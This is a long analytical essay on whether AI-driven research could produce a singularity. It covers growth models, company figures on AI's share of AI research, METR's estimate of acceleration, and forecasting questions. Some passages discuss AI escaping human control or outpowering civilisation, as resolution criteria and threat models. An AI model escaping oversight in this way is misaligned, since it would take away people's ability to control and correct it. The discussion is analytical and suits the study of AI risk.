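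He also argued that being good at a task differs from being able to improve the way one learns it. Deep-learning systems had become much better at recognising speech by 2016, but this had not helped them to improve deep learning, and people had made all the advances. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine have since weakened the argument by improving parts of AI systems, but Cunningham and colleagues report a result that gives it some support. METR set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones.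 Using more agents won't help much if they can't find the harder improvements.

Thorstad argues more generally that ideas get harder to find, whoever is looking, because the difficulty lies in the problems. He cites the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, which fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He also cites research on computer chips, where productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by spending vastly more.

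Moore's law is an odd example for him to choose. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period, while an eighteen-fold increase in effort is a little more than four doublings. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which makes $r$ about 5, far above the threshold. So research can become much less productive without ruling out acceleration, provided that its output supplies the researchers. Chips didn't meet that condition, since a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research on chips, so the high $r$ doesn't mean that chip progress was about to accelerate explosively.

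Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather forecasts. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The growth model is consistent with this because it depends on the amount of research labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many copies of the same machine researcher, even if no copy is more intelligent. The extra copies may add little, in which case $a$ is small and $r$ may be below 1.

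Thorstad's argument about how long rapid growth would last is stronger. To support the idea that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines, Chalmers compared what Turing designed with what an average person could have designed. Thorstad replies that one comparison, from the earliest years of computing when easy discoveries were most plentiful, can't show that growth will stay fast through many tenfold increases. An estimate of $r$ from a few years of recent data can't show this either. Davidson and Houlden in effect accept this, since they make $r$ fall as software improves.

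### Computers, experiments and time

Automating the researchers doesn't add computing power, which machine researchers need both to think and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of its models.

Davidson and Houlden assume that extra thought can always partly make up for missing experiments, for instance through better choices of what to test. Suppose instead that every improvement needs an experiment of a fixed size. Once the machine researchers can think of more experiments than the computers can run, adding researchers does nothing, and $a$ falls to zero. With $b = 0.5$, software then grows only as the square of time. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers estimated that having a tenth of the computing power would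 slow their progress by 40 per cent. That suggests a bottleneck less severe than in the fixed-size case, but guesses about working with fewer computers are weak evidence for what millions of machine researchers could do. Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt to measure the bottleneck from the companies' own data as inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same computers could run more of them as software improved. This reply works if the efficient experiments remain informative. Cunningham and colleagues note that much past progress in algorithms helped mainly on larger computers. A discovery made on a small model may therefore be of little use on a big one, and without more computing power, capability might stop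 rising however good the algorithms became. They add that researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected ever larger computers, and that machines limited to existing computers might look for different ones.

Even with unlimited computers, some research steps would have to happen one after another. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. Standard models assume that enough researchers could double it that quickly.

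Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better simulators and better ways of coordinating AI agents raise this limit, but someone has to invent them. If the limit rises as fast as the number of machine researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but later. If it rises too slowly, full automation speeds up growth but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. In his model, a value of $r$ below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a value above 1 no longer guarantees one.

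### How sharp the threshold is

The equation puts the threshold exactly at $r = 1$, so no convention is needed to set it, as one is for the end of twilight. But the threshold would be much less sharp to anyone living through it. If $a$ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months, the process accelerates forever when $b$ is 0.59 and slows down forever when $b$ is 0.61. Yet after ten doublings, or about five years, the next doubling takes 5.6 months in the first case and 6.4 months in the second. A late product launch or a shortage of chips could hide that difference completely.

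The threshold also depends on what we measure. Walsh observes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale, and nobody knows which scale is right. Efficiency is easier to measure because it has a natural unit, the computing power that a better algorithm saves. But Cunningham and colleagues show that efficiency can accelerate while useful abilities do not. AI might improve rapidly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as optimising code, but remain mediocre at the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

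They also expect progress to come in "growth spurts", in which the process passes the threshold and then falls back. Suppose training a model requires two procedures that now cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that procedure cheaper might set off an acceleration, but even if it became free, the total cost would only halve, which is the $1/(1-f)$ limit again with $f = 1/2$. Another spurt could begin when AI learned to improve the other procedure. A forecaster would then have to say whether the singularity was the first crossing, the longest or the last.

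### Whether people would still be at work

The growth condition can be met while people still contribute to research. Suppose that a fixed human team works with a growing number of machines, and that 1 per cent more machine labour adds $s$ per cent to the total research effort. The exponent $a$ becomes $sa$, and progress accelerates if $sa$ is greater than $b$. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, this happens once $s$ exceeds five-sixths, so the team could still have almost a sixth of the influence on research.

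That result assumes that more machine labour can always make up for a shortage of human time, in which case the threshold comes before human work ends. But if every project includes, for example, ten days of human judgement that nothing can shorten, the speed-up has a fixed limit, and the threshold for lasting acceleration can't be reached until machines take over those ten days as well. Real research is presumably somewhere between these two cases, but the data to show where don't exist yet.

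Growth might accelerate without machine researchers, as in Kremer's model of population growth. Kendiukhov gives a similar model in which the economy and AI each help the other grow. Cunningham and colleagues include more realistic loops of this kind, in which revenue from more capable AI buys chips and data that improve the AI further. Their combined condition adds the strength of these loops to that of the software loop, so the total could pass the threshold when software research alone did not, even though people would still be building the chip factories and power stations.

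Human work could also end without an acceleration, as in the earlier case of the slow machine that designs its successor, or in the growth model with $b = 0.7$, where machines do all the research and each doubling takes longer than the last. Walsh similarly objects that nothing marks out human intelligence as a tipping point. Kendiukhov's model switches to faster growth exactly when AI matches its engineers, but only because he put the switch there. He grants that faster growth could begin earlier, through people and machines working together.

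## How much of AI research machines now do

AI companies now publish figures for how much of their own research and engineering is done by AI. Anthropic's figures range from 26 per cent to more than 90 per cent, depending on what it counts. Estimates of how much faster research has become are far more modest. In the most thorough estimate, which METR published in November 2026, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace.

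### Shares of code

Code is the easiest work to count. Google said in April 2026 that AI produced 75 per cent of its new code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase. The figure was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic counts the lines of code that reach production and that its tools can trace to Claude. This leaves out scripts and experimental code, which the company's leaders have included when putting Claude's share at 90 per cent or more. The tools miss some of Claude's lines, and other programs automatically generated some of the fifth not traced to Claude, so people probably typed less than a fifth of the production code.

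In late 2025 several articles reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said AI wrote 90 per cent of the company's code. Redwood Research argued in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that it did not. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said that AI wrote all of his code, while a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the figure for the whole company was between 70 and 90 per cent. Shares elsewhere were much lower. Fortune gives about 30 per cent for Microsoft in April 2025, and cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29 per cent of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

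The share of code written by AI can rise without people writing less. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that code, the remaining 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times the engineer's daily total in 2024. Some of the remainder is generated automatically, and engineers report typing less, but that decline can't be inferred from the share alone. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

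### How much work Claude "leads"

Research also involves a great deal of work that isn't code. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which tries to cover all of it. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that starts at AL0, where AI plays no part. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

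- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises.
- **AL5, fully autonomous:** AI identifies a problem, works out what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without human involvement.

Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

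The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned its automation level.

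The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent probably exaggerates how abruptly the work changed. If people gradually direct a task less closely, the index doesn't change until the task moves from AL3 to AL4, when the whole task counts at once. In August at least 64 per cent of the work was at AL3, so a fairly small change in how people supervise Claude could make the index jump again. A slightly stricter rater could lower it just as sharply.

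Using Claude as the rater is an obvious weakness. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk and that there is no standard method. A rater that relies on written records may also miss human work that leaves few of them, such as a lunch conversation that settles which experiment to run next. The percentage also depends on how much weight each step gets.

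### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached a milestone it had set itself, an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or about three-quarters of the combined hours. Before June, their total running time had been less than the hours people worked. An hour of an agent's work does not necessarily achieve as much as an hour of a researcher's. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* also notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

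OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by kind of work, using a taxonomy from Epoch AI with six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, agents also gave much more technical help and monitored many more training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. A plan is usually shorter than the program that carries it out, so planning would account for a small share of tokens even if agents did a good deal of it.

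The agents still often needed help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. The count doesn't distinguish minor help, such as telling the agent where to find a file, from major help, such as supplying the idea that made the project succeed. The definition of an intern includes tasks several times longer than these, and OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

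OpenAI reported that success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. The writer Ramez Naam, who reviewed the companies' charts in September 2026, thought the results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat. Both could be right. Researchers presumably give agents tasks they expect the agents to manage, so success on those tasks could rise while results on a fixed set stayed the same.

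### Acceptable results

AI agents can complete research that no researcher would want. In two case studies from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering and would have scored almost perfectly on a count of engineering steps, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and authors may be hard to please about questions they have already answered themselves.

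Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

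Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The first test shows improvement from one model to the next, which was its purpose, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

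Outside the AI companies, software releases have grown much less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

### The pace of progress

Anthropic has also examined whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, reported no such acceleration but did not rule out a smaller one. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

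METR examined the same question inside the company for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. On its main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

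In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

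A doubling of the pace is not the same as a doubling due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively put about 80 per cent of it down to AI. Suppose that the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and that AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI's help the pace would have been 1.2, so the AI-attributable acceleration is

$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7$$

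which falls short of twofold. If the pace has actually tripled, the same calculation gives $3/1.4$, or about 2.1, which passes. The calculation assumes that AI gave no help in the earlier period. If it gave some, progress without AI would have been slower than 1.2, and AI's full effect would be larger.

METR staff also questioned Anthropic's position on its own safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that by her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

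### High shares with modest acceleration

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the 26 per cent figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much.

Machines' share of AI research work can overstate how much they increase useful output, mainly because they add work as well as taking it over. Suppose a team makes 100 useful changes to its software each year by hand. With Claude it makes 500 changes, and Claude writes the extra 400, but only 70 of those help to build a better model. Claude writes 80 per cent of the changes, but useful output is only 1.7 times what it was.

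Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were no doubt worth having, but it doesn't follow that Claude saved the company four years, because work of this kind wouldn't have been done otherwise.

The work that people still do also limits the gain. By the formula for partial automation, research would run only 1.35 times as fast if the tasks Claude leads had taken 26 per cent of researchers' time and Claude had cut that time to zero. In practice, people still spend time supervising those tasks. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

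The eightfold rise in code is some evidence that these limits aren't rigid. Thomas Kwa, whose colleagues at METR don't all agree with him, points out that if coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, even instant coding could increase the amount of code only up to a limit. If other work had taken half of everybody's time, the amount of code could at most double. The engineers have evidently gone well past that, either because other work has become faster too or because they now use more code for each idea. Someone replying to Kwa suggested something like the second explanation, that teams use the extra code to test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

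Research also needs more than labour. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. By October, staff in informal polls reported an average of about 12 times with the best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. But even a true twelvefold gain could speed up progress only modestly. In the growth model, if the return to research labour is 0.3, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, multiplying labour by 12 makes progress $12^{0.3}$, or about 2.1, times as fast. This result may be close to METR's estimate by luck, since a return of 0.6 would give 4.4.

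AI could speed up progress enormously while doing very little of the work. If a machine did one research task in ten thousand, but in that task found a way to halve the cost of training models, it would still have done only 0.01% of the tasks.

### The measures and the definitions

The published figures therefore bear on different definitions of the singularity.

| Measure | Latest reading | Definition it bears on | Main weakness |
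|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code | Google: 75% (April 2026); Anthropic: over 80% (May 2026) | By producer, if one counts steps | Includes work that nobody would otherwise have done |
| Work that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | By producer, if supervision doesn't count as production | Claude rates itself |
| Work that Claude does with no human involvement | None in any measured area (August 2026) | By producer, in the strict sense of a closed loop | Claude rates itself |
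| OpenAI's four- to eight-hour tasks that needed help | Over half of successes (the six months before September 2026) | By producer, if one asks whether people could leave | Treats trivial and decisive help alike |
| Speed of Anthropic's progress | About twice the earlier pace (October 2026) | By pace | Covers mostly tasks with clear answers |

These figures show that the singularity hasn't happened under a definition that requires full autonomy, such as the first alternative in Smart's. Someone who counts supervised work as machine production could say that machines had taken over a quarter of the work at one company by August. Nobody has yet proposed a reason why a quarter, or any other fraction short of the whole, should mark the singularity.

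If the singularity is defined by the pace of change, a doubling is a large change for an AI laboratory but far short of the transformation of human life that Kurzweil had in mind. It also doesn't establish whether progress now speeds itself up, which Cunningham and colleagues doubted earlier in the year. A single comparison of one year with the years before it can't distinguish self-accelerating progress from a one-time gain. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of them changed several times during the investigation and it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

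None of the measures tests the definition by prediction limit.

### What outsiders can check

Almost all of these numbers come from the companies they describe. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that outside knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies also have mixed incentives, because high automation may appeal to investors but alarm regulators. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026.

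METR's investigation is the main exception. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staff, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, according to thezvi, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for the result.

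Readers can't retrace METR's reasoning, however. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

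Some ways of improving these measurements wouldn't require disclosing secrets. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR recommended larger staff surveys with different framing and more finely graded answers. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures such as the automation index, so that Claude and its makers are no longer the only judges. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking the capital share of research spending, the part that pays for things like computers rather than people. That share should rise if machines were replacing researchers. It would also rise if a company merely bought more computers for its existing staff, but an accountant could audit it, unlike a rating of who "led" a task.

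## Whether the crossing can be forecast

Better measurements would show how much AI research is already done by machines, but not when they will take over the rest. A forecast could concern the date of that takeover, the speed of progress afterwards, or the world that follows. These are separate questions, so being unable to see past the singularity does not rule out estimating its date. A doctor can predict roughly when a baby will be born without knowing what the child will be doing at forty.

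### Dates without descriptions

Vinge held that the world after the singularity was unknowable, yet he said when he expected it to begin. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) stood by the dates he had given in 1993. He said people had since learned nothing about the world after the singularity, because the leading minds in it "would be beyond us". He thought people might know more about the period leading up to it.

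In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea, and several of the commenters thought even the aftermath might be knowable. Bostrom separated three claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what followed. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. That third claim means that knowledge of the later world is impossible, not just that people now have little of it. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't foresee the effects of their actions.

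Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected the world to end up reflecting whatever values the makers had given the superintelligence, so forecasters could list the values those makers might plausibly hold and work out where each would lead, though he granted that working this out might prove too hard. The method works only if the makers succeed in passing on the values they intend, which is a large assumption.

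Hanson saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead rather than a wall across the future. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that calling something predictable means only that some outcomes are likelier than others. In 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to be very confident of it. Nielsen added that physics excludes some futures, since even a superintelligence presumably can't send messages faster than light. These exclusions are safer than Bostrom's predictions, but we learn less from them about how anyone will live.

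Even if the aftermath of the singularity were completely unpredictable, that would not prevent forecasts of when it begins. Unpredictability affects the date only if the singularity is defined as the point where prediction fails, because the forecaster then has to say who will lose the ability to predict. Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's contributors, thought most people had already lost it, because they had never tried to understand where technology was going.

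The speed of the change is a bigger problem for anyone trying to date it. Vinge imagined that the world might be transformed within a month or two, or even a day or two. The philosopher Max More, also in Hanson's collection, had no doubt that machines would reach human level, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because a superintelligence would still need money, factories and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Everybody will agree on the date to within a few weeks if the change is as fast as Vinge imagined, but the surge More expected may not have a date at all. Vinge allowed for a slower change in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, which described a "soft takeoff" that takes years, perhaps with its "exact beginning and end points a matter of debate".

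Forecasters can use economic output to measure the speed of the change. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) discusses questions of this kind on Metaculus, a site that scores its users' predictions. World output doubles about every 20 years, or grows by roughly 3.5 per cent a year. Growth would jump from that rate to an extreme one if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, but would first go through a period of merely very high growth if machines improved step by step. Economists could tell which had happened without deciding who deserved credit for the improvement. But such growth would come after machines had taken over research, perhaps years after if factories take as long to build as More thought, so the answers to these questions wouldn't show when the takeover itself happened.

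### Dates that have passed, and dates that haven't

In a prediction that Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes, Good imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, at a cost of $10^{8.7 \pm 1.0}$ dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion. Later, in a 1965 passage that organism.earth reprints, he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

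Both dates have passed, and both the guess of 1978 and the 1965 prediction were wrong. How badly the 1965 prediction failed depends on what probability Good had in mind. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Good meant 51 per cent, his score is $0.51^2$, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got with a forecast of 50 per cent. If he meant 95 per cent, it is 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

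In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He named calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims about the next thirty years for the last thirty years.

Vinge based the range largely on trends in computer hardware. Researchers at a 1992 workshop had disagreed about how far the largest computers fell short of a human brain. A minority put the gap at no more than a factor of a thousand, while others thought it could be as much as ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the smaller gap closes in 15 years and the larger one in 50, which gives dates of 2007 and 2042. Most participants expected the gap to close in ten to forty years. Vinge recognised that closing it would not supply the software. Chislenko later remarked that if people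 could model only a small insect, a million times more speed and memory would just let them model many very fast insects.

The lower end of Vinge's range has held up, since hardly anyone claims that technology created superhuman minds before 2005. The upper end can't fail until 2031. If it does fail, that would mean only that the outcome would have surprised him, since he didn't say how unlikely he thought it was.

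Some dates given for the singularity were targets rather than predictions. Yudkowsky, who also contributed to Hanson's collection, had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", but he explained that this was a target. His actual guess was the same as Vinge's range. Companies now publish similar targets, and missing one may show only that the work was harder than managers hoped.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 will be hard to judge even when the date arrives. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045 and enhance their intelligence a millionfold. Smith, in a blog post for the Times of Israel, quotes Kurzweil's 2005 definition, which gives a factor of trillions, and his newer one, which gives a factor of millions. It will be possible to check whether such brain connections exist, but no existing test could distinguish a person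 a million times more intelligent from one a thousand or a trillion times more intelligent.

Kurzweil's nearer predictions are easier to check. In an interview with Science Friday, he recalled predicting in 1999 that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He had also predicted that by then there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer that can do anything a person can. Judges following published rules could quickly determine whether a machine passes the Turing test. AGI is harder to check because testers would have to cover everything a person can do.

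### A bet on being overpowered

A forecasting question needs a resolution criterion, a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. *How many years until the singularity?* (2022) is a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that users write. Its creator promised to try to settle the bets when a recursively self-improving AI "outpowers the combined might of human civilization".

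The criterion covers who produces the technology, through the phrase "recursively self-improving", but it is mainly about power. It doesn't specify which kind of power, and an AI could surpass humanity in different kinds decades apart. It might control more money than all governments combined, be able to win a war against everybody, or persuade people so well that it never needed to fight. Nobody could be sure it would win such a war unless one took place. It's also unclear what belongs to human civilisation. If a company owns the AI, the AI's power is arguably part of civilisation's combined power, so it can't exceed the total. If the total includes only the AI tools on people's own side, along with other human power, the threshold rises whenever those tools improve.

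One commenter saw a version of this problem. He described a powerful but passive AI that leaves its safeguards alone and stays under human control. He called it a "superhuman pet" and thought it would be a large improvement on Google but not a singularity. He would have counted an AI as a singularity if it had escaped control but was benevolent, or if people only thought they controlled it. His test is therefore whether humans have lost control of the machine, regardless of what it can do or invent. Good's docile machine would not count as a singularity under that test, no matter how many successors it designed.

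The creator replied that the market did require "a runaway singularity". This probably excludes the pet, but it is circular because it uses "singularity" to define "singularity". A machine's rate of improvement could also run away while the machine still obeyed every instruction.

Traders' average answer was 23 years from December 2022, which comes to the end of 2045, Kurzweil's year. The agreement may mean very little. Answers could run only from 1 to 100, and the market's creator told people who expected more than a century to bet on the top of the range. If six traders in seven expected the singularity after 10 years and the seventh expected it never, entering 100, the average would be

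$$\frac{6 \times 10 + 100}{7} \approx 23$$

and most of the traders would actually be predicting 2032.

Betting on such an event also has a flaw that better wording can't remove. As AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, explains, a market can't reward a correct prediction if the outcome prevents the payout. Imagine a market with real money in which everyone thinks the singularity has an even chance of arriving by 2040, and that if it does, there is an even chance that money will be worthless afterwards. A bet on yes then pays out usefully a quarter of the time, while a bet on no does so half the time. Traders will be indifferent between the two at a price $p$ where

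$$\frac{0.25}{p} = \frac{0.5}{1-p}$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. The market would show 33 per cent although every trader believed 50. Play money weakens this effect, since few people plan their retirement around it, but it weakens the reward for being right as well.

Other markets on the site come closer to definitions of the singularity. Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* requires "consensus or compelling evidence" of a rapid cycle of self-improvement, and excludes a machine that briefly surpasses people and then stops improving. It doesn't specify whose consensus is needed.

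Manifold's *5-Year Super-Exponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* has the most careful wording. It requires that AI systems themselves largely drive the advances and that doubling times shrink fairly smoothly for five years. A steady exponential curve fitted to the early part of the period must also underpredict the later part. In the earlier growth model with $r = 1.2$ and a first doubling of six months, for example, software doubles about 16 times in five years, compared with 10 times on a steady curve. The difference would be easy to detect, since software would improve about 65,000-fold instead of about a thousandfold.

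The weak point is the choice of measure. The creator asked for any "reasonable scalar measure" of capability, which leaves open Walsh's problem of which scale to use. The producer condition is also loose, because the creator's examples of advances driven by AI include "AI‑assisted research". A laboratory where human scientists still do much of the work might therefore satisfy it.

### Narrower events

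Forecasters can avoid the word "singularity" by asking about a particular change in AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the arrival of an "automated coder" as a milestone, meaning an AI that could replace all the coding staff at a leading AI company. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described as a system that can carry out larger research projects by itself.

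Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, chose a much stricter event. In May 2026 he gave about a 30 per cent chance that by 2027 an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement, and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. If the first figure runs to the end of 2027, he thinks that an event which hasn't happened by then has a chance of about 43 per cent of happening in 2028 alone:

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.30}{1 - 0.30} \approx 0.43$$

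"No human involvement" means a closed loop, so even a formality that required a person would rule it out, as it would for Smart's "fully autonomous" technology. A company might keep a person to approve each training run, because of a law or its own caution, long after its machines had stopped needing one. The forecast is therefore partly about what companies will allow, and a forecast of what machines can do would need different wording.

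Anthropic's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI is based on a doubling of the pace. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that the company has announced it may soon meet that definition. The paper also shows that a modest threshold can be passed quickly. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, up from 3.1 in mid-August. A forecast made in the summer of when the figure would pass five can already be checked, but the result does not show whether or when a singularity will occur.

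Questions about general AI attract more forecasters. One on Metaculus is titled "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, do well on exam and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. In late July 2026, the forecasters' combined prediction was October 2032. Another Metaculus question, on "weakly general" AI, has easier criteria, which include a good score in school mathematics and learning the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The combined prediction for that question was August 2028.

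These tests are concrete, but they have little to do with whether people or AI systems design the next machine. The general question would stay open if an AI did all the world's laboratory research but couldn't fit a small plastic wheel. A system that passed every test might still be no use at research.

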